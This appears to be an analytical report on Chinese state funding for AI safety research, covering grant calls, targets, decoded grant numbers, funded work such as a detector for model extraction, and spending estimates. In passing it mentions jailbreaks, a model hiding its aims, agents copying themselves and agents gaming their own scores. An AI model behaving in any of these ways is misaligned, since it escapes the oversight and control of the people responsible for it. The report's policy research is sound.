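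The citation target is the best designed because it combines two measures, accuracy and detection rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are invented. A tool that passed every citation would be 95 per cent accurate, but it would fail the detection requirement, which is to catch at least 45 of the 50. Even so, if accuracy means the share of all judgements that are correct, a tool could meet the target with 100 mistakes. If five were missed fakes and 95 were false alarms, only 45 of the 140 citations it flagged, about a third, would be invented. A scientist might tolerate that in a tool that only checks references, but not in one that also "repairs" the 95 genuine ones.

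The 15 per cent target is more ambiguous. If a model makes false statements in 20 per cent of its answers, a relative fall of 15 per cent would cut the rate to 17 per cent, whereas a fall of 15 percentage points would cut it to 5 per cent. The relative reading is more likely, because the office didn't use the Chinese word for percentage points (百分点) and a rate below 15 per cent couldn't fall by 15 points. On this reading, the target is modest. The office also set no starting rate and named no model, and a poor model is probably easier to improve than a good one.

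The gap between the targets is also puzzling. A tool that repaired 90 per cent of all hallucinations would cut the rate by about 90 per cent, but the office wants a cut of only 15 per cent. Most likely, the 90 per cent target applies to the kinds of error in the benchmark, and the office expects many errors in real use to be of other kinds or to escape the tool. If so, the 15 per cent target better indicates how much scientists would gain. The office sensibly requires that the model's general abilities don't decline, which should stop a team from reducing errors by making the model refuse difficult questions.

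The task doesn't mention deception or loss of human control. A tool that checks claims against the literature would catch some lies, because it would flag false claims whatever their cause. It would be much less useful against a model that makes only true claims while hiding its aims. The guideline's closest requirement to this problem is to assess the model's chain of reasoning and to warn of and suppress "violations" (违规), which it doesn't define.

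The feasibility target doesn't cover misuse. The tools only have to judge whether an experiment can be done, so a workable plan for making a pathogen more infectious would pass. Better tools might also help someone correct a plan that didn't work. The office didn't specify the ten new types of security risk, so a team could include dangerous experiments among them, but it doesn't have to.

### The next five-year plan

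Future calls may reflect the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026), a newsletter's review, found much more on AI safety in the new plan than in the previous one. The new plan calls for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the only specific risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. MOST has already funded research on similar subjects, so the plan alone gives officials little reason to write different tasks.

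The newsletter mentions no special programme on AI security, though a general plan wouldn't necessarily name one. None of the seven special programmes that the industry ministry (工业和信息化部) opened in December 2025 has AI security in its title, but individual tasks may cover it. The industry minister said in 2026 that AI must remain under human control, according to aisafetychina. His ministry writes the calls for those seven programmes, so it could add a research task based on that statement.

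The National Natural Science Foundation of China also funds research on explainability. Its *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* calls for basic research on explainable and general AI methods.

### Ten tasks out of 132

Sorted by their main object, the ten tasks fall into five types.

| Call | All tasks | Testing and defending models | Protecting data and models in training | Safety of one application | False statements | Law and oversight |
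|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaproject 2018 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Megaproject 2020 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Megaproject 2021 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Megaproject 2022 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyberspace Security Governance 2022 | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Social Governance and Smart Society 2023 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Megaproject 2026, first batch | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
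| Total | 132 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Five of the ten tasks come from the megaproject and five from the two special programmes. Including the bank task is debatable because half of it is about synthetic data, and a stricter reader might leave out the car task as ordinary engineering. A looser rule would give a much higher total, because robustness or explainability appears somewhere in many of the other tasks. Calls outside these seven, including any later ones under "Cyberspace Security Governance", could also change these counts.

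None of the ten tasks has a target for frontier risks such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Some of the methods could still help. If they worked on large, powerful models, backdoor detection might help find hidden behaviour and formal verification could set firm limits on what a system does. The most obvious place for frontier risk in the current tasks is the hallucination task's list of ten new security risks, and the winning teams will probably help decide what goes on it.

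## What have the funded teams produced, and how large is the effort?

Officials have published most of the calls for proposals, but lists of the winning teams are hard to find. Outsiders usually have to infer what the money paid for from research papers, in which Chinese authors credit their grants by number.

### Reading a grant number

In a grant number such as 2020AAA0107700, the first four digits give the year, the letters indicate the funding channel, and the last seven digits identify the project. AI megaproject teams have used AAA for grants from the 2018 and 2020 calls, and ZD for grants from 2021 on. Key Program numbers have YF and a third letter for the broad field, such as B for high technology or C for social development. A search for YFB alone would therefore probably miss projects from "Social Governance and Smart Society". These meanings are inferred from how teams use the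 numbers, as no official key has been found.

ZD alone doesn't identify an AI project, because brain science teams use it too. The next two digits seem to indicate the field, with 01 for AI and 02 for brain science. The final two digits usually mark a sub-project. In its 2020 guideline, MOST (科技部) allowed each funded project up to five sub-projects and ten participating organisations, so a paper that credits 2020AAA0107703 may come from a university that didn't lead the bid.

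Even correctly matching a paper to a grant doesn't show how much of the work the grant paid for. Papers often credit several grants, and authors don't usually explain what each one contributed. If a paper credits the megaproject, the natural science foundation and a province, all three funders can count it as their own. Teams also have a reason to credit a grant on more papers, since a long list looks good at the final assessment.

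The overlap is especially heavy at Zhejiang University's cybersecurity school, which reported more than 50 major national and provincial projects over three years, including some from both channels and from the industry ministry. When a group has that many grants, an outsider can tell what the researchers worked on but mostly has to guess which grant paid for it.

### Zhejiang University and stolen models

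Grant 2020AAA0107700 seems to be Zhejiang University's project under the 2020 task on AI security theory and a verification platform, but no public award notice has been found to confirm this. The university's cybersecurity school says in its introduction that it leads a Science and Technology Innovation 2030 major project. It also lists AI security as one of its four research fields, but it doesn't connect the two. Kui Ren, the school's dean, works on AI security and would be an obvious project leader, though this is also unconfirmed.

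The 2020 call offered an average of about 25 million yuan per task, for one or two projects lasting three to five years. A project under the security task would therefore have received very roughly 13 to 25 million yuan from the state. It should have finished by now or be close to finishing, but its final assessment doesn't seem to be public.

*FDINet* (2023), by Feng Xue, Zhan Qin, Kui Ren and colleagues, is an example of the school's research from those years, whichever grant paid for it. It deals with model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries to a company's model and trains a copy on the answers. A neural network turns each input into a set of internal values, called features, and the researchers noticed that the features of an attacker's queries differ from those of the training data. They measured this difference with a "feature distortion index" and trained a detector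 to recognise suspicious values of the index.

They tested the detector against six extraction attacks, using four datasets and four types of network. It detected two of the attacks every time. On a dataset of traffic signs, it raised an alarm after only 50 queries, with an average confidence of 96 per cent. It was also more than 91 per cent accurate at identifying attackers who had split their queries between several accounts.

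These are good results for image classifiers, but the method assumes that normal queries resemble the training data. That assumption is reasonable for a model that only reads traffic signs. People ask a general chatbot about almost anything, so an attacker's questions would be much harder to tell from everyone else's. The problem has become more important since 2023 because companies that sell access to large models worry about copying, but this method would need a lot of work before it could help them.

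This research has close ties to industry. Xue was previously a senior security expert at Alibaba and Ant Group, and the school has joint laboratories with both companies and with Huawei. These ties probably help with matching funds, and may also explain why a project on AI security covers the theft of commercial models.

### Beihang University's testing platform

Other security work came from projects with a different main purpose. A laboratory at Beihang University, whose members include Xianglong Liu, developed methods and tools for testing AI algorithms as part of a project to build an open-source community for "new generation AI". That phrase suggests the project belonged to the megaproject, but the laboratory's project page gives no grant number to confirm this. The team planned quality standards, tools to locate faults in a model, and demonstrations on images, text and speech.

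*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) appears to come from the same effort. Researchers often tested a defence against a few attacks and reported the model's accuracy, and someone else soon broke the defence. The framework instead uses 23 measures to evaluate robustness. Some concern the test data, such as how many of the network's neurons the test inputs activate and whether a person could notice the attacker's changes. Others concern the model's structure and behaviour under attack.

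The researchers applied the measures to three standard image datasets and released their software, which included 15 adversarial attacks, 19 kinds of input corruption not designed by an attacker, and 10 defences. Users could add their own models, run competitions, and test models in simulated settings such as driving and automatic checkouts. This is useful public infrastructure, and close to what MOST asked for in the 2020 security task. But a platform of this kind checks whether a model gives the right answer to a damaged input, which leaves out many of the ways an AI agent that writes code or sends email can fail.

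### Two trails that go cold

No public record seems to name the winner of the 2022 task on legislation for trustworthy AI. Some of the team's proposals and reports may well be public but lack a grant number. Officials don't normally credit a research project when they use its ideas in a draft law.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, is a more promising case because its papers on large models often list grant numbers beginning with 2022ZD. This suggests funding from the megaproject's 2022 call, whose task on foundation models is the closest match to the laboratory's work. None of the laboratory's safety papers has been matched to a specific task. If some of them do credit a foundation model grant, the state has paid for more safety research than its task titles suggest, though those papers could be small side projects on a grant meant mainly to make models more capable.

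### A rough estimate of the money

No official total for AI safety research funding seems to exist. The budgets of the calls allow a rough estimate for 2020 to 2022, assuming each security or governance task received the average amount for its call.

| Call | Tasks on the safety, security or governance of AI | Average state money per task (million yuan) | Estimate (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
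| Megaproject 2020 | 2 | 25 | 51 |
| Megaproject 2021 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Megaproject 2022 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Cyberspace Security Governance 2022 | 3 | 17 | 51 |
| Total | 7 | | 157 |

The total is 22 million dollars over three years of calls, at about seven yuan to the dollar. It may be lower, because a study of legislation should cost less than a chip or a foundation model. Matching funds would raise the total considerably. In the megaproject, the four tasks account for just over 4 per cent of the money MOST offered in its four calls, or about 106 million of 2,436 million yuan. Without the task on shared driving, the share is just over 3 per cent.

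Chinese experts have called for much more. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported that one expert wanted at least a fifth of researchers to work on safety and another wanted it to receive 10 per cent of capital. In November 2023 a group that included the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who chaired the national AI governance committee, supported an international call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety. These proposals cover companies as well as the state, so they aren't targets for the megaproject. Even on a generous definition, though, safety's share of the megaproject is less than half of the 10 per cent figure.

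### The natural science foundation's smaller call

In late 2024 the National Natural Science Foundation of China opened a call on data science and AI (“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南) that came closer to frontier safety than any of the tasks in the two channels. It offered 35 million yuan for 10 to 15 projects of 2 to 3 million each, all running through 2025 and 2026. Its 12 topics fell under three headings, one of which was AI governance and safety.

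The three topics under that heading cover:

- risks from AI agents, including agents that work together, and ways to assess them
- weaknesses inside models, the detection and correction of abnormal behaviour, and watermarks that protect a model's copyright
- recognition of AI-generated content, fairness, value alignment, and red-teaming, which means testing a model by attacking it.

Applicants could choose their own titles and goals and didn't have to cover a whole topic. The foundation set no numerical targets, so a team could investigate why alignment fails without promising a 90 per cent success rate. This is probably a better way to fund a young field, because nobody knows yet what a good target would be. The foundation also asked for tests on Chinese hardware and software and for plans to release algorithms as open source.

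The sums are small, however. If the foundation divided the money evenly between topics, the three on governance and safety would together receive just under 9 million yuan. The topic that includes red-teaming and value alignment would receive about 3 million, enough for one project. The budget for the whole call is only slightly larger than that of an average megaproject task in 2022.

The term "value alignment" is also ambiguous. Chinese regulators already require developers to test public chatbots for content that violates "core socialist values", according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI. A project on value alignment could help a company pass that test but do little to help control more capable systems. The methods overlap, though, because both kinds of work involve training a model to follow rules and checking whether it does.

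### More papers than the calls would suggest

Chinese research on frontier safety has nevertheless grown quickly. Concordia AI counted about seven papers a month in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Its later figures, as summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), are around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. These later figures cover single months, which can be unusual, but an increase from 18 to 57 is too large for that to explain.

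The number of main research groups has grown much less, from 24 at the end of 2024 to 28 in the 2026 report. In its earlier review, Concordia AI counted a group if at least one member had been the main senior author of three or more frontier safety papers. So most of the new papers probably come from established groups that publish more, or from researchers who have written only one or two. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, which depend heavily on state grants.

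"Frontier safety" is a broad label here. Most of the 2024 papers were about alignment and robustness, including defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. Fewer dealt directly with severe harm, though some studied how AI agents could be misused in science and how safely language models handle chemistry. More recently, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covered Chinese papers on safer protein models and on AI agents that copy themselves, but it didn't trace their funding.

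Private money is unlikely to explain much of the growth. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the figures don't list AI safety separately. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Foreign charities must register an office or work through a Chinese partner.

Companies could pay for more of this research, but *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that China's leading AI developers treat safety as a legal duty more than a research priority. There are signs that this is changing. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported on a safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their own scores.

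### Does the money reach frontier risk?

Concordia AI told Sixth Tone that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. MOST had already funded several AI security tasks by then, so the criticism makes most sense if it refers to frontier risk. The published calls still support that narrower criticism. The omission of frontier risk may be deliberate. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

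The state doesn't publish all its tasks, so the estimate of 157 million yuan may be incomplete. Zhejiang University's cybersecurity school, for example, lists a programme under the masked name "GFXXX", in which GF probably stands for *guofang* (国防), national defence. Secrecy is normal in defence research and doesn't indicate a task's subject. A hidden task could be about preventing loss of control or about making drones harder to jam, so the existence of unpublished tasks isn't evidence of spending on frontier risk.

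Some work on robustness should carry over to more capable systems. Jailbreaks are a kind of adversarial attack, so experience attacking image classifiers helps a researcher attack chatbots. The tools themselves seem to carry over less well, judging by the Zhejiang detector. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that, in its own tests of leading models, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Robustness research mainly helps with misuse, because it assumes that the attacker is a person outside the system.

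The best-supported reply is that state laboratories receive money directly, without bidding for a task. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's 2026 count, a large share for one institution. The city governments of Shanghai and Beijing set up AI safety and governance laboratories in 2024, and at least three government-backed institutes had published frontier safety tests by the end of that year. The state is clearly paying for some research on frontier risk outside the two channels, but the amount is unknown because these laboratories don't publish separate safety budgets.
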